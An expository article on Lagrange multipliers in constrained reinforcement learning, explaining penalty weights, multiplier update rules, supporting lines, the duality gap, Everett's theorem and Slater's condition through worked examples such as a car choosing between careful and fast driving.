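# Lagrange multipliers in constrained reinforcement learning: supporting hyperplanes and the duality gap

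## Training for reward under a limit on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can while keeping a separately measured cost, on average, within a stated limit. The reward measures success at the task, such as parcels delivered or goals reached, and the cost measures whatever the designer wants to limit, such as collisions, wear on a machine, or harmful answers from a chatbot. The usual technique is to multiply the cost by a weight and subtract it from the reward, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing that weight.

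The mathematics of constrained Markov decision processes (MDPs) predates its use in safety research. Borkar (1988), in *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes*, recast the control of a random process as a choice from a convex set of "occupation measures", which record the discounted share of time the process spends in each state-action pair. Borkar hoped that convex analysis would help with constrained problems, and called the results "only a small beginning". Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave the subject a book-length treatment, motivated by engineering problems in which a single controller has to limit delays and losses while keeping throughput high. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later proposed constrained MDPs as the standard way to write down safety requirements for agents that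 learn by trial and error. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, still base their account of the field on this framework.

### The constrained problem

At each step t in reinforcement learning, an agent in state s_t takes an action a_t, receives a reward r(s_t, a_t), and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on s_t and a_t. This model is called a Markov decision process. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action at each step. It is stationary if these probabilities depend only on the current state.

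Chance enters through the world and often through the policy too, so one policy produces many different runs, or episodes. Training therefore aims at an average, the expected return:

R(π) = E[ r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Many experiments drop the discount and add up the rewards over a fixed-length episode.

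A constrained Markov decision process has a second signal, the cost c(s, a). Its expected total C(π) has the same form as R(π), with c in place of r. The designer also sets a budget d, and the problem becomes:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

Each kind of cost has its own budget. Some papers instead require additional rewards to stay above thresholds, which is the same problem with the signs reversed.

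*Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of a suite of simulated robot tasks, illustrates the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for every completed trip. The reward is the fare income, each collision has a cost of 1, and the limit is the number of collisions the designer will accept. In the suite itself, the default cost is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) sets a limit of 25 on one of these tasks, which allows an average of at most 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode.

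The limit applies to the average cost over episodes, so a robot that takes no unsafe steps in half its episodes and 50 in the other half meets a budget of 25. That may be acceptable when the harm is minor, such as scuffed paint, but it is a poor guarantee against rare disasters. Ray and colleagues mention stricter alternatives, including a cap on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some level, a cap on the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes, and a separate limit in every state.

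In an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. This need not hold once expected cost is limited. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives a two-state example in which the best stationary policy has to randomise, and how much it randomises depends on how often episodes start in each state.

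### The Lagrangian

The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The number λ is the multiplier, measured in reward per unit of cost. A policy loses λ for each unit of expected cost above the limit and gains λ for each unit below it.

If a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers the Lagrangian L without bound. If its cost is within the limit, λ = 0 minimizes L, which then equals the plain reward. The constrained optimum is therefore the policy whose smallest value of L over all λ is highest. In practice, we fix λ first and then train for the policy with the highest L at that λ, which may give a different answer.

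The reversed order is popular because it needs no new learning algorithm. With λ fixed, the two expected sums combine term by term:

L(π, λ) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(s_t, a_t) − λ c(s_t, a_t) ) ] + λd

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, so any standard method can be used. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that picking the weights amounts to designing a single reward that encodes every requirement, which is difficult because good rewards are hard to design even for one task.

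### A weight held fixed and a weight that moves

The simplest approach is to use a fixed penalty weight, a λ that the designer chooses before training. For the car, λ is the penalty for each collision. If trips earn enough reward, the car does best by driving recklessly despite the penalties. OpenAI recommended choosing an acceptable collision rate instead and adjusting the penalty until the car meets it.

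The basic rule for adjusting the fine is one line long:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the latest measurement of the policy's cost and η is a small positive step size. The multiplier rises in proportion to the excess after a round of policy training whose cost is above the limit, and falls after a round whose cost is below it. The max keeps the multiplier from turning negative, since a negative multiplier would reward the agent for incurring cost. With d = 25 and η = 0.01, a round with a measured cost of 40 adds 0.15 to the multiplier, and a following round with a cost of 20 subtracts 0.05.

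The rule uses neither the reward nor an estimate of the correct multiplier. As long as the multiplier does not hit zero, it equals its starting value plus η times all the overspending so far, net of underspending. Stooke and colleagues recognised this as what control engineers call integral control. It responds late, because the basic rule starts to raise the multiplier only after the measured cost has crossed the threshold. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes the multiplier as a penalty that should increase as cost approaches the threshold.

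The rule takes small steps because jumping straight to the λ that minimises the Lagrangian would make λ switch between two extremes. For a policy with a given cost, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so its minimiser is zero when the cost is below budget and the largest permitted value when the cost is above. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "bang-bang" switching and proposes a smoother response. A small η also avoids it, but more crudely.

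Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) observe in *Position*, a paper against fixed penalties in deep learning, that a fixed weight is the special case η = 0. The multiplier then stays at its starting value.

### Why safety work prefers a stated budget

Safety requirements are usually stated as limits, such as a maximum number of collisions or amount of exposure. Ray and colleagues object to hand-picked penalty weights because nobody can check before training which weight corresponds to which limit. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything.

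A multiplier that works for one task may not work for another. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the corresponding multiplier ten times larger, as Stooke and colleagues note. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep of fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 over five simulated tasks. Agents kept more than 75% of their unpenalised return at tested multipliers up to 1 in DarkRoom, 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant.

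The designer therefore has to search for a coefficient, and each trial is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs to find a coefficient that brought a neural network within one percentage point of 50% sparsity. They also trained a small classifier under the requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%. None of 20 penalty coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the 70% target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the update rule, 15 did. They concede that a finer sweep of coefficients might well find one that works, so the comparison slightly favors the rule.

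Their other argument is more about safety than convenience. An outsider can check whether the trained model stays within its budget, and raising the budget is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

Methods that adjust the multiplier still need some numbers set by hand. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the software library OmniSafe, warns that the method is sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and step size. High values may reduce reward, and low values may lead the agent to break the constraint. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a bad step size means solving the right problem badly, while a bad weight means solving the wrong problem. That distinction is fair in principle, but their evidence for easy tuning comes from a classifier, and Stooke and colleagues saw costs oscillate, or overshoot and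 settle slowly, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. In reinforcement learning, accountability is a stronger reason to state a budget than ease of use.

A limit on expected cost is also useful only if the cost function captures the behaviour it is meant to limit. Critics say the framework moves the problem of specifying safe behaviour from the reward to the cost function without solving it. Ray and colleagues agree that costs must be specified, but reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also be used to learn costs. They also conjecture that a cost for striking a person would transfer between jobs better than a reward for assembling widgets. When the designer only has a preference and can't justify any particular limit, a fixed penalty may represent that preference more accurately.

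### Three questions about the multiplier

Writing a budget into the problem does not guarantee that the trained policy keeps to it. Suppose, for illustration, that the car has two driving styles and a budget of 1 expected collision per episode. Careful driving earns a reward of 100 per episode and causes no collisions, while fast driving earns 160 and causes 3 collisions on average. A car that chooses its style at random at the start of each episode, driving fast with probability 1/3, causes exactly 1 expected collision and earns 120 on average, which is the most any policy can earn within the budget.

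At λ = 20, the best Lagrangian value equals the best constrained reward, 120. Careful driving scores 100 − 20(0 − 1) = 120, and fast driving scores 160 − 20(3 − 1) = 120. If the operator forbids the coin, perhaps to make the car behave the same way every day, the best reward within the budget drops to 100, but the best Lagrangian value is still at least 120 at every multiplier. The smallest difference, 20, is the duality gap. Whether there is a gap therefore depends on the policy class, the set of policies that training can produce. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero when the class contains every randomised policy, rewards are bounded and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit.

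Maximising the Lagrangian at that multiplier may not return the constrained optimum, even when randomising between policies is allowed. At λ = 20, careful driving, fast driving and every mixture of the two give the same Lagrangian value, 120. A learning algorithm can therefore maximise the Lagrangian correctly and return pure fast driving, which causes three times the permitted collisions. Szepesvári calls the step from the right multiplier to the right policy "seriously flawed" for this reason. Some policy without randomisation always maximises the Lagrangian, but there may be no such policy that solves the constrained problem.

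If the car starts at λ = 0 with η = 3 and learns the best driving style afresh in each round, it drives fast for four rounds while λ climbs through 6, 12 and 18 to 24. It then drives carefully until λ falls through 21 to 18, where it speeds up again and λ returns to 24. This cycle repeats forever, so λ never settles at 20. Averaged over a cycle, the car earns 120 with 1 collision per episode, which is exactly the constrained optimum, but whenever training stops, the final policy is either purely careful or purely fast. In real training, cost measurements are also noisy and policies are only partly trained. Convergence proofs have relied on a multiplier that moves more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent may therefore go through many over-budget rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

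## The penalty weight as the slope of a supporting line

The weight of 20 in the car example is the slope of a line on a graph with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. Each policy is a point on this graph, with careful driving at (0, 100) and fast driving at (3, 160). The line through these two points rises by 60 units of reward over 3 collisions, so its slope, which is the multiplier, is 20 units of reward per collision.

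The achievable set consists of the points of all the policies that training can produce. In *Network Optimization*, lecture notes on data networks, Neely (2014) observes that an engineer who has this set can look for the best operating point without knowing the physical task behind it. Results about routing packets or sharing radio power that depend only on the shape of the set therefore also apply to trained agents.

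Suppose training can produce only three policies, all deterministic. Policy A has cost 0 and reward 0, policy B has cost 4 and reward 3, and policy C has cost 10 and reward 10. If the cost budget is 4, only A and B meet it. B has the higher reward of the two, so it is the constrained optimum.

### Sliding the line upwards

For a fixed weight λ, the policy with the highest Lagrangian is the one with the highest R − λC. The points where R − λC equals k form the line R = k + λC, which has slope λ and moves straight up as k increases. At the highest k for which the line still meets the achievable set, at least one achievable point lies on the line and all the others lie on or below it, so it is a supporting line. Every policy whose point lies on this line maximises the Lagrangian.

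Now follow the line across to the budget, where its height is k + λd. For a policy π on the line, k equals R(π) − λC(π), so the height is

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

This is the policy's Lagrangian value, so the dual function g(λ), the highest Lagrangian value at weight λ, is the height of the supporting line at C = d. Boyd and Vandenberghe draw the same picture for minimisation problems in *Convex Optimization*, but they measure the constraint from its limit, so the supporting line crosses the vertical axis at the value of the dual function.

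For the three policies and a budget of 4, the heights are as follows.

| λ | Line through A: 4λ | Line through B: 3 | Line through policy C: 10 − 6λ | g(λ) | Lagrangian maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 | policy C |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | policy C |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3 | 4.6 | 4.6 | policy C |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | A and policy C |
| 1.1 | 4.4 | 3 | 3.4 | 4.4 | A |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 | A |

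No weight selects policy B. It beats policy A only when λ is at least 1.17, and it beats policy C only when λ is at most 0.75. Setting λ to 0.9 selects A, which uses two and a half times the budget, and setting it to 1.1 selects C, which earns no reward. The dual value, the minimum of g(λ), is 4 and occurs at λ = 1.

### Why the theorem needs a convex set

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, every boundary point of a convex set in two dimensions has a line through it with the entire set on one side. In three dimensions the line becomes a plane, and in higher dimensions a hyperplane. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, a textbook appendix, describes the theorem as geometrically obvious but says that proving it takes some work.

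The important step in the proof starts with a point outside a closed convex set. The line through the nearest point of the set, perpendicular to the segment joining the two points, has no point of the set on its outer side, the side containing the outside point. If it did, convexity would put the whole segment from the nearest point to that other point in the set, and points near the start of this segment would be closer to the outside point than the nearest point is, a contradiction. As the outside point moves towards a chosen boundary point, a limit of these lines gives a supporting line there.

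The three policies do not form a convex set because the set does not contain the segments between them. Policy B has no supporting line of the kind the Lagrangian requires, because any line through B that is shallow enough to pass above A passes below C.

The concave envelope is the lowest concave curve on or above the achievable set, like a string pulled taut over the points. In the example, it is the straight segment from A to policy C, and its height at cost 4 is 4, which equals the dual value. They are equal because the region under the envelope is convex, so some line touches the envelope at the budget and stays on or above it everywhere else. The dual value therefore cannot exceed the envelope's height at the budget. It cannot be lower either, because any line above the achievable set is itself a concave curve above the set, so it cannot pass below the envelope.

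Because λ cannot be negative, the touching line cannot slope downward. If the budget were 12, policy C would satisfy the constraint, the best line would be horizontal, and the dual value would be 10 at λ = 0. Neely accounts for this by adding to the set every point that is worse than an achievable one, with more cost or less reward, so that the envelope levels off after its peak instead of falling. The touching line might also be vertical, in which case no finite λ describes it, but that can happen only when the budget equals the lowest cost any policy can reach.

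### Weak duality and the gap

For any policy π within the budget and any λ ≥ 0,

R(π) ≤ R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) ≤ g(λ)

The first inequality holds because C(π) − d is zero or negative. The second holds because g(λ) is the highest Lagrangian value of any policy. So no policy that meets the budget can have a return above the dual value. This result, weak duality, needs no assumption about the shape of the achievable set. On the graph, a policy that meets the budget is at or to the left of the budget, and on or below the line. The line does not slope downwards, so its height at the budget is at least the policy's return.

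Rosenberg's *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe's Convex Optimization* derives weak duality from a more general inequality about the order of two choices. If λ is fixed before the policy is chosen, the learner can optimise against a known λ, which can raise the result but not lower it.

The duality gap is the height of the envelope at the budget minus the best reward of any policy that meets the budget. In the example, it is 4 − 3 = 1.

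Weak duality also gives an upper bound on reward that an operator can use without knowing the best multiplier. At λ = 1.1, the dual function is 4.4, so an operator who has policy B knows that no feasible policy beats its reward by more than 1.4. The bound is guaranteed only if training found the policy that maximises the Lagrangian, because a half-trained policy gives a lower value, which may not be an upper bound.

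If B earns 6 instead of 3, it moves up to (4, 6). It then matches or beats A when 4λ ≤ 6 and C when 10 − 6λ ≤ 6. B is therefore optimal for every λ from 0.67 to 1.5, tying with C at the lower end and with A at the upper end. The dual value is 6, which B earns within the budget, so the duality gap is zero.

The achievable set is still three isolated points, so it is still not convex. But a zero gap at a particular budget does not require convexity. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* states the condition using a curve that gives the best attainable value for each limit. In terms of reward and cost, the method works at a budget if and only if some line touches this curve at that budget and stays on or above it everywhere else. With B at (4, 6), such a line exists at a budget of 4 but not at 5. At 5, the best single policy is still B, with a reward of 6, but the envelope has risen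 to 6.67, so the gap is 0.67. Convexity is useful because it removes the gap at every budget above the minimum cost.

### The multiplier as a price

The slope of the supporting line can be read as an exchange rate between budget and reward. If λ is the optimal multiplier and the budget rises by a small amount δ, the best attainable reward rises by about λδ. Economists call this rate a shadow price, because it is the most reward worth giving up per unit of extra budget. If the budget is already loose enough that it doesn't limit the reward, λ is zero.

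The approximation holds when the best reward changes smoothly with the budget. Boyd and Vandenberghe also give a version that needs no smoothness. Suppose the gap is zero at the current budget, with multiplier λ, and the budget then changes by u, up or down. The height of the supporting line at the new budget is different by λu, and weak duality still applies, so

best reward at d + u ≤ best reward at d + λu

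This limits how much reward a looser budget can add and sets a minimum on how much a tighter budget loses, but it sets no maximum on that loss. If the multiplier is small, a looser budget would not help much, but a tighter one could still lose a lot of reward.

In the example with B at (4, 6), B is a corner of the envelope. The slope drops from 1.5 on the left to 0.67 on the right, and every slope in between belongs to a valid supporting line, so training might settle on any multiplier in that range. Along the envelope, one more unit of budget raises the return by 0.67, and one unit less lowers it by 1.5. An operator who sees a multiplier of 0.7 might conclude that tightening the budget by one unit would lower the return by about 0.7. The actual drop is 1.5 if policies can be mixed. If they cannot, only A satisfies a budget of 3, and the return drops by 6.

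Reading the multiplier as the reward gained per unit of extra budget also requires a zero duality gap. With B back at (4, 3), the best multiplier is 1, but raising the budget from 4 to 5 gains nothing if the operator must use a single policy. The best reward stays at 3 until the budget reaches 10, then jumps by 7. The multiplier is the slope of the envelope, and the best reward from a single policy does not follow the envelope.

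### The dual function's slope is the unspent budget

For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ with slope d − C(π), the unused part of the budget. The dual function is the maximum of these lines at each λ, so it is convex whatever the shape of the achievable set. Paternain and colleagues emphasise that in reinforcement learning the search over policies is non-convex and has a huge number of dimensions, while the search over multipliers is convex and has one dimension per constraint.

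Suppose π is a Lagrangian maximiser at λ. At any other weight λ′, the dual function is at least as high as π's Lagrangian value:

g(λ′) ≥ g(λ) − (C(π) − d)(λ′ − λ)

The right-hand side is a straight line in λ′ that touches the graph of the dual function g at λ and lies on or below it everywhere else. The slope of such a line is called a subgradient, and it replaces the derivative where g has a kink. Here the slope is d − C(π), the negative of the constraint violation. The usual update rule is therefore a step downhill on g, and it doesn't need the reward because the slope depends only on the cost.

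With B at (4, 3) and λ = 0.5, training returns policy C, which is 6 over budget. The dual function has slope −6 there, so a larger multiplier lowers it. At λ = 1.5, training returns A, which is 4 under budget, and the slope is +4. The minimum is at λ = 1, where the slope jumps from −6 to +4 and neither maximiser has zero violation. An update rule that measures one maximiser at a time therefore never measures zero violation and keeps changing the multiplier, which is why the car's multiplier kept cycling. With B at (4, 6), the dual function is flat at its minimum between λ = 0.67 and λ = 1.5. Training returns B throughout that interval, and B's violation is zero, so the multiplier stops changing once it gets there.

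### Everett's theorem and the budgets no multiplier reaches

If a policy π maximises R − λC for some λ ≥ 0, then π has the highest reward of all policies whose cost is at most C(π). The policy may miss the intended budget, but it solves the constrained problem with budget C(π). This is Everett's main theorem applied to policies. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, used the theorem as the basis of a general method for allocating resources, which allows any real-valued objective on any set, with any finite number of resource limits. *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) restates the theorem.

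The proof takes two lines. Let π′ be any policy that costs no more than π. Since π maximises R − λC,

R(π′) ≤ R(π) − λ(C(π) − C(π′)) ≤ R(π)

None of this requires convexity, continuity or derivatives. In the example, a weight of 0.5 gives policy C and a weight of 1.5 gives policy A. C is the best policy for a budget of 10 and A is the best for a budget of 0, but neither is the best for a budget of 4.

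To meet a chosen budget, Everett guessed a multiplier, found the maximiser, compared its cost with the budget and guessed again. This works well if the maximiser's cost changes continuously with λ. Neely points out that bisection then finds the right weight, given one weight that puts the cost above the budget and one that puts it below. In the example, the maximiser's cost drops from 10 to 0 as λ passes 1, so bisection converges to λ = 1 and never finds B. Neely calls points like B "hidden". Brooks and Geoffrion warned that in many practical problems no multiplier gives a cost exactly at the required limits, and that the best hope may be a maximiser whose cost comes close.

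Whether any weight selects a policy with a cost close to the limit of 4 depends on how closely spaced the policies are along the envelope, and the size of the gap is a poor guide to this. If B moves to (4, 3.9), the gap shrinks to 0.1, but every weight still selects A or C, whose costs are as far from 4 as before.

Everett called the method "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is a true solution, and reported that it succeeds "in a surprising fraction of cases". Charnes and Cooper (1965) disputed the label in *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*. They described simple problems, with nonconvexity only in the objective, in which every multiplier gives an immediate answer but they could see no way to combine the answers into even an approximate solution. The two claims are compatible. The method never returns a policy that is suboptimal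 for its own cost, but when the budget is 4 it can still return policy C, which is optimal for a cost of 10, so the name "fail-safe" is misleading.

Brooks and Geoffrion also relaxed Everett's requirement that the maximiser's cost equal the budget. They noted that if the multiplier is zero, the cost only needs to be at or below the budget, since the constraint then doesn't reduce the best achievable reward. If the multiplier is positive and the maximiser is under budget, it may not be optimal, but by weak duality the best reward within the budget exceeds the maximiser's reward by at most λ times the unused budget. At λ = 1.1, policy A leaves 4 units unused, so its reward is at most 4.4 below the best. The actual gap is 3.

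The Lagrange multiplier condition from calculus is local, so a hidden point can satisfy it even though no penalty weight makes that point a global maximum of the Lagrangian. Suppose we replace B with a dial x that runs from 0 to 10 and gives a policy with cost x and reward x²/10, so that policies A and C are its two ends. At a budget of 4, the best setting is x = 4, with reward 1.6. The curve's slope there is 0.8, so at λ = 0.8 the derivative of the Lagrangian is zero. But x = 4 gives the lowest Lagrangian value on the dial, 1.6, compared with 3.2 at x = 0 and 5.2 at x = 10. Neely shows that a search for points with zero derivative can find hidden optima that a global search misses. Gradient ascent is not such a search, because it moves away from x = 4, climbing to 10 if it starts at x = 4.1 and going to 0 if it starts at x = 3.9.

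Rewriting the cost constraint can also let a multiplier select a point that none could select before. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* gives the problem of maximising x subject to √x = 2, for which no multiplier works, and then writes the same constraint as x² = 16, for which a multiplier of 1/8 works. Similarly, if we square the expected costs and the budget for the three policies, the points become (0, 0), (16, 3) and (100, 10), with a budget of 16. The same policies meet the budget, but B now lies above the segment from A to C, and any weight between 0.083 and 0.19 selects it. However, a squared expected cost is not a sum over time steps, so we lose the main convenience of the Lagrangian in reinforcement learning, which is that the penalty reduces to a new reward r − λc.

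### Strict feasibility

Even a convex achievable set can lack a usable multiplier, because its supporting line may be vertical. Suppose the policies have costs between 0 and 1, and the best reward at cost C is √C. If the budget is zero, the best feasible reward is also zero. For any λ of at least 0.5, the maximiser of √C − λC has a cost of 1/(4λ²), and the dual function is 1/(4λ). The cost is 0.0025 at λ = 10 and 0.000025 at λ = 100, but it never reaches zero. The dual function approaches zero as λ grows, so there is no duality gap, but no finite multiplier attains the limit because the shadow price at a zero budget is infinite.

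In this problem, the multiplier λ never converges under the basic update rule. Every round of training returns a policy slightly over budget, so every update raises λ. If each round maximises exactly, λ grows roughly as the cube root of the number of rounds, and the total overspending grows with it.

Strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition, rules this out. It requires some policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. Such a policy lies to the left of the vertical line at the budget, while the worse-than-achievable points that Neely adds to the set extend to the right of it, so the vertical line cannot have the whole set on one side. The supporting line must then have a finite slope. The strictly feasible policy also limits how steep it can be. If the policy s has cost below d, its Lagrangian value at the best multiplier λ* cannot exceed the dual value D, and therefore

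λ* ≤ (D − R(s)) / (d − C(s))

In the three-policy example, A has reward 0 and leaves 4 units unspent. With B at (4, 3), the bound is 4/4 = 1, which equals the multiplier. With B at (4, 6), the bound is 6/4 = 1.5, which is the top of the valid range. An operator who knows a safe policy and has an upper estimate of D can use this formula to cap the multiplier before training. The cap is weaker when the safe policy is closer to the budget.

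When costs cannot be negative, strict feasibility always fails for a budget of zero, such as "no collisions at all", because no policy can have a cost below zero. But strict feasibility is sufficient for a finite multiplier, not necessary. Neely explains that the vertical-tangent problem cannot arise if the set is the convex hull of finitely many points, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them. The set then has finitely many straight edges, and each corner on its upper boundary has a supporting line of finite slope. Boyd and Vandenberghe give the corresponding rule for linear programs, which have a linear objective and linear constraints. If a finite linear program has a feasible solution and a finite optimum, strong duality holds, meaning that the duality gap is zero, even without a strictly feasible point. Constrained MDPs with finitely many states and actions can be written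 as finite linear programs when all randomised policies are available.

A finite multiplier can still be inconveniently large. With the original three policies and a budget of zero, any λ of 1 or more makes A a maximiser, and any λ above 1 makes it the only one. If we add a fourth policy with cost 0.001 and reward 0.5, the multiplier has to be at least 500 for A to remain a maximiser. When a multiplier climbs into the hundreds, its size alone therefore doesn't show whether it is approaching a large finite value or will grow without bound.

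### Several budgets at once

With K separate costs, each policy becomes a point in K + 1 dimensions, one for each cost and one for reward. The Lagrangian has a multiplier for each budget:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ₁(C₁(π) − d₁) − … − λ_K(C_K(π) − d_K)

With K constraints, the supporting line becomes a hyperplane whose slopes in the K cost directions are the multipliers. The dual function is the hyperplane's height above the point (d₁, …, d_K), and the duality gap is again the envelope's height there minus the best reward achievable within the budgets. Each multiplier is the shadow price of its own budget, and the K violations, with their signs reversed, form a subgradient of the dual function. A single policy must have costs strictly below all K budgets to keep the hyperplane from being vertical; having one policy that rarely collides and another that saves energy is not enough.

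Finding the multipliers is harder when there are several, because there is no longer a single number to raise or lower. Everett left the choice of the next guess largely open, and Brooks and Geoffrion proposed using linear programming to choose it. Their procedure keeps a list of the policies found so far. A linear program finds the hyperplane that is lowest at the budgets, among those that have no negative slopes and pass on or above every policy on the list. Its slopes become the next multipliers. The operator then finds a policy that maximises the Lagrangian for these multipliers, adds it to the list, and repeats the process until no policy lies above the hyperplane.

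In the original three-policy example, the list starts with only A. The lowest line is then horizontal, so the first multiplier is 0 and the maximiser is policy C. With policy C added to the list, the lowest line has slope 1, so the next multiplier is λ = 1. No policy lies above this line, so the procedure stops after two maximisations with the exact dual value, 4, while the basic update rule would still be taking small steps. With finitely many policies, the procedure always ends after finitely many rounds, but each round requires a full maximisation, which in reinforcement learning means a training run. The linear program also assigns a weight to each policy on its list, here 0.6 to A and 0.4 to policy C. Brooks and Geoffrion interpret these weights as the probabilities of a randomised strategy, and add that where such strategies are acceptable, the problem "should have been written" that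 way.

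## Why there is no gap when every randomised policy is allowed

Mixing policies removes the gap in the three-policy example. An agent that follows A in 60% of episodes and C in the other 40% has an expected cost of 4 and an expected reward of 4, which equals the dual value. B, which earns 3, is no longer the constrained optimum. Mixing also removes the gap in any discounted constrained MDP with finitely many states and actions. In these MDPs, a single stationary policy that randomises its actions achieves the same expected cost and reward as the mixture, so the agent does not have to draw a policy at the start of each episode.

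### Which set has to be convex

A randomised stationary policy is a table giving the probability of each action in each state. The set of these policies is convex because averaging two tables entry by entry gives another valid table. The convexity of this set does not by itself guarantee a zero gap. Slater's theorem, as stated in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), gives strong duality only when the whole problem is convex. For a maximisation problem, this requires a concave objective, but expected reward is not a concave function of the action probabilities.

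The duality gap depends on the curve v(b), the best reward of any policy whose cost is at most b. If this curve is concave, it has a supporting line at every budget above the lowest achievable cost, so the gap is zero at those budgets.

A convex achievable set makes v concave. Given the best policies for two budgets, b₁ and b₂, convexity guarantees a policy whose cost and reward are the averages of theirs. Its cost is at most (b₁ + b₂)/2, so v at that budget is at least the average of v(b₁) and v(b₂). The same argument works for any other weighting. Even if the lower edge of the achievable set curved inward, v would still be concave, because policies with poor rewards do not affect it.

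### Two gates and two ways to average

Suppose an agent meets two gates in a row. It passes gate 1 with probability p and, if it does, passes gate 2 with probability q. Passing both gates earns a reward of 1, so the expected reward is pq. Passing gate 1 incurs a cost of 1, so the expected cost is p.

"Always go" (p = q = 1) earns 1, and "never go" (p = q = 0) earns 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives p = q = 1/2, which earns 1/4. The reward is therefore not concave in the action probabilities, since a concave function would give at least 1/2 at the midpoint. It is not convex either, because p = 1, q = 0 and p = 0, q = 1 both earn 0, but their midpoint earns 1/4.

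*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves non-concavity with a reward of the same product form. One policy makes each of the two required choices with probability 3/4 and earns 9/16 of the prize, while another makes each with probability 1/4 and earns 1/16. Their average is 5/16, but the policy halfway between them earns only 4/16. The result holds for action probabilities and for softmax parameters, the unrestricted numbers that many policies convert into probabilities. Non-concavity does not always prevent training from finding the best policy at a fixed multiplier, however. The same paper proves that gradient ascent on the action probabilities gets arbitrarily close to the best return in a finite MDP if training episodes can start in every state.

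Now let the agent toss a fair coin before the episode and follow "always go" on heads and "never go" on tails. It earns 1/2 on average. The table gives the expected number of times the agent takes each action.

| Policy | Pass gate 1 | Stop at gate 1 | Pass gate 2 | Stop at gate 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never go | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between them | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
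| p = q = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The coin-toss row is the average of the two rows above it. The stationary policy p = 1/2, q = 1 has the same row and needs no coin at the start. Here q = 1 because an agent that has reached gate 2 under the coin toss must have drawn "always go", so it should pass. Averaging the action probabilities gives the wrong policy because it gives half the weight at gate 2 to "never go", which never reaches that gate.

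With p and q free, the agent can achieve any cost from 0 to 1 and any reward from 0 up to that cost. These cost-reward pairs form a triangle, which is convex. At a budget of 1/2, the best reward is 1/2. The dual function is max(0, 1 − λ) + λ/2, and its minimum, at λ = 1, is also 1/2, so the gap is zero even though pq is not concave.

### Occupancy measures

The rows of the table are a simple case of an occupancy measure. For a discounted problem, the definition is

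ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. If the episode continues with probability γ after each step and otherwise ends, then ρ(s, a) is the probability that the agent's last step is to take action a in state s. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, mention this view of the discount factor as a random stopping time.

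Expected reward and cost are weighted sums of the entries:

R(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a)

C(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ c(s, a) ρ(s, a)

Both are linear in ρ. The products of probabilities that spoiled concavity, such as pq, are now inside ρ.

The entries of ρ cannot be arbitrary, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there. Write μ(s) for the probability of starting in s and P(s | s′, a′) for the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. Then for every state s,

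Σ_a ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

The left side is the share of time spent in s, and the right side is the total flow into s. These flow constraints are linear equations, one for each state. Together with ρ(s, a) ≥ 0, they are the only restrictions on ρ.

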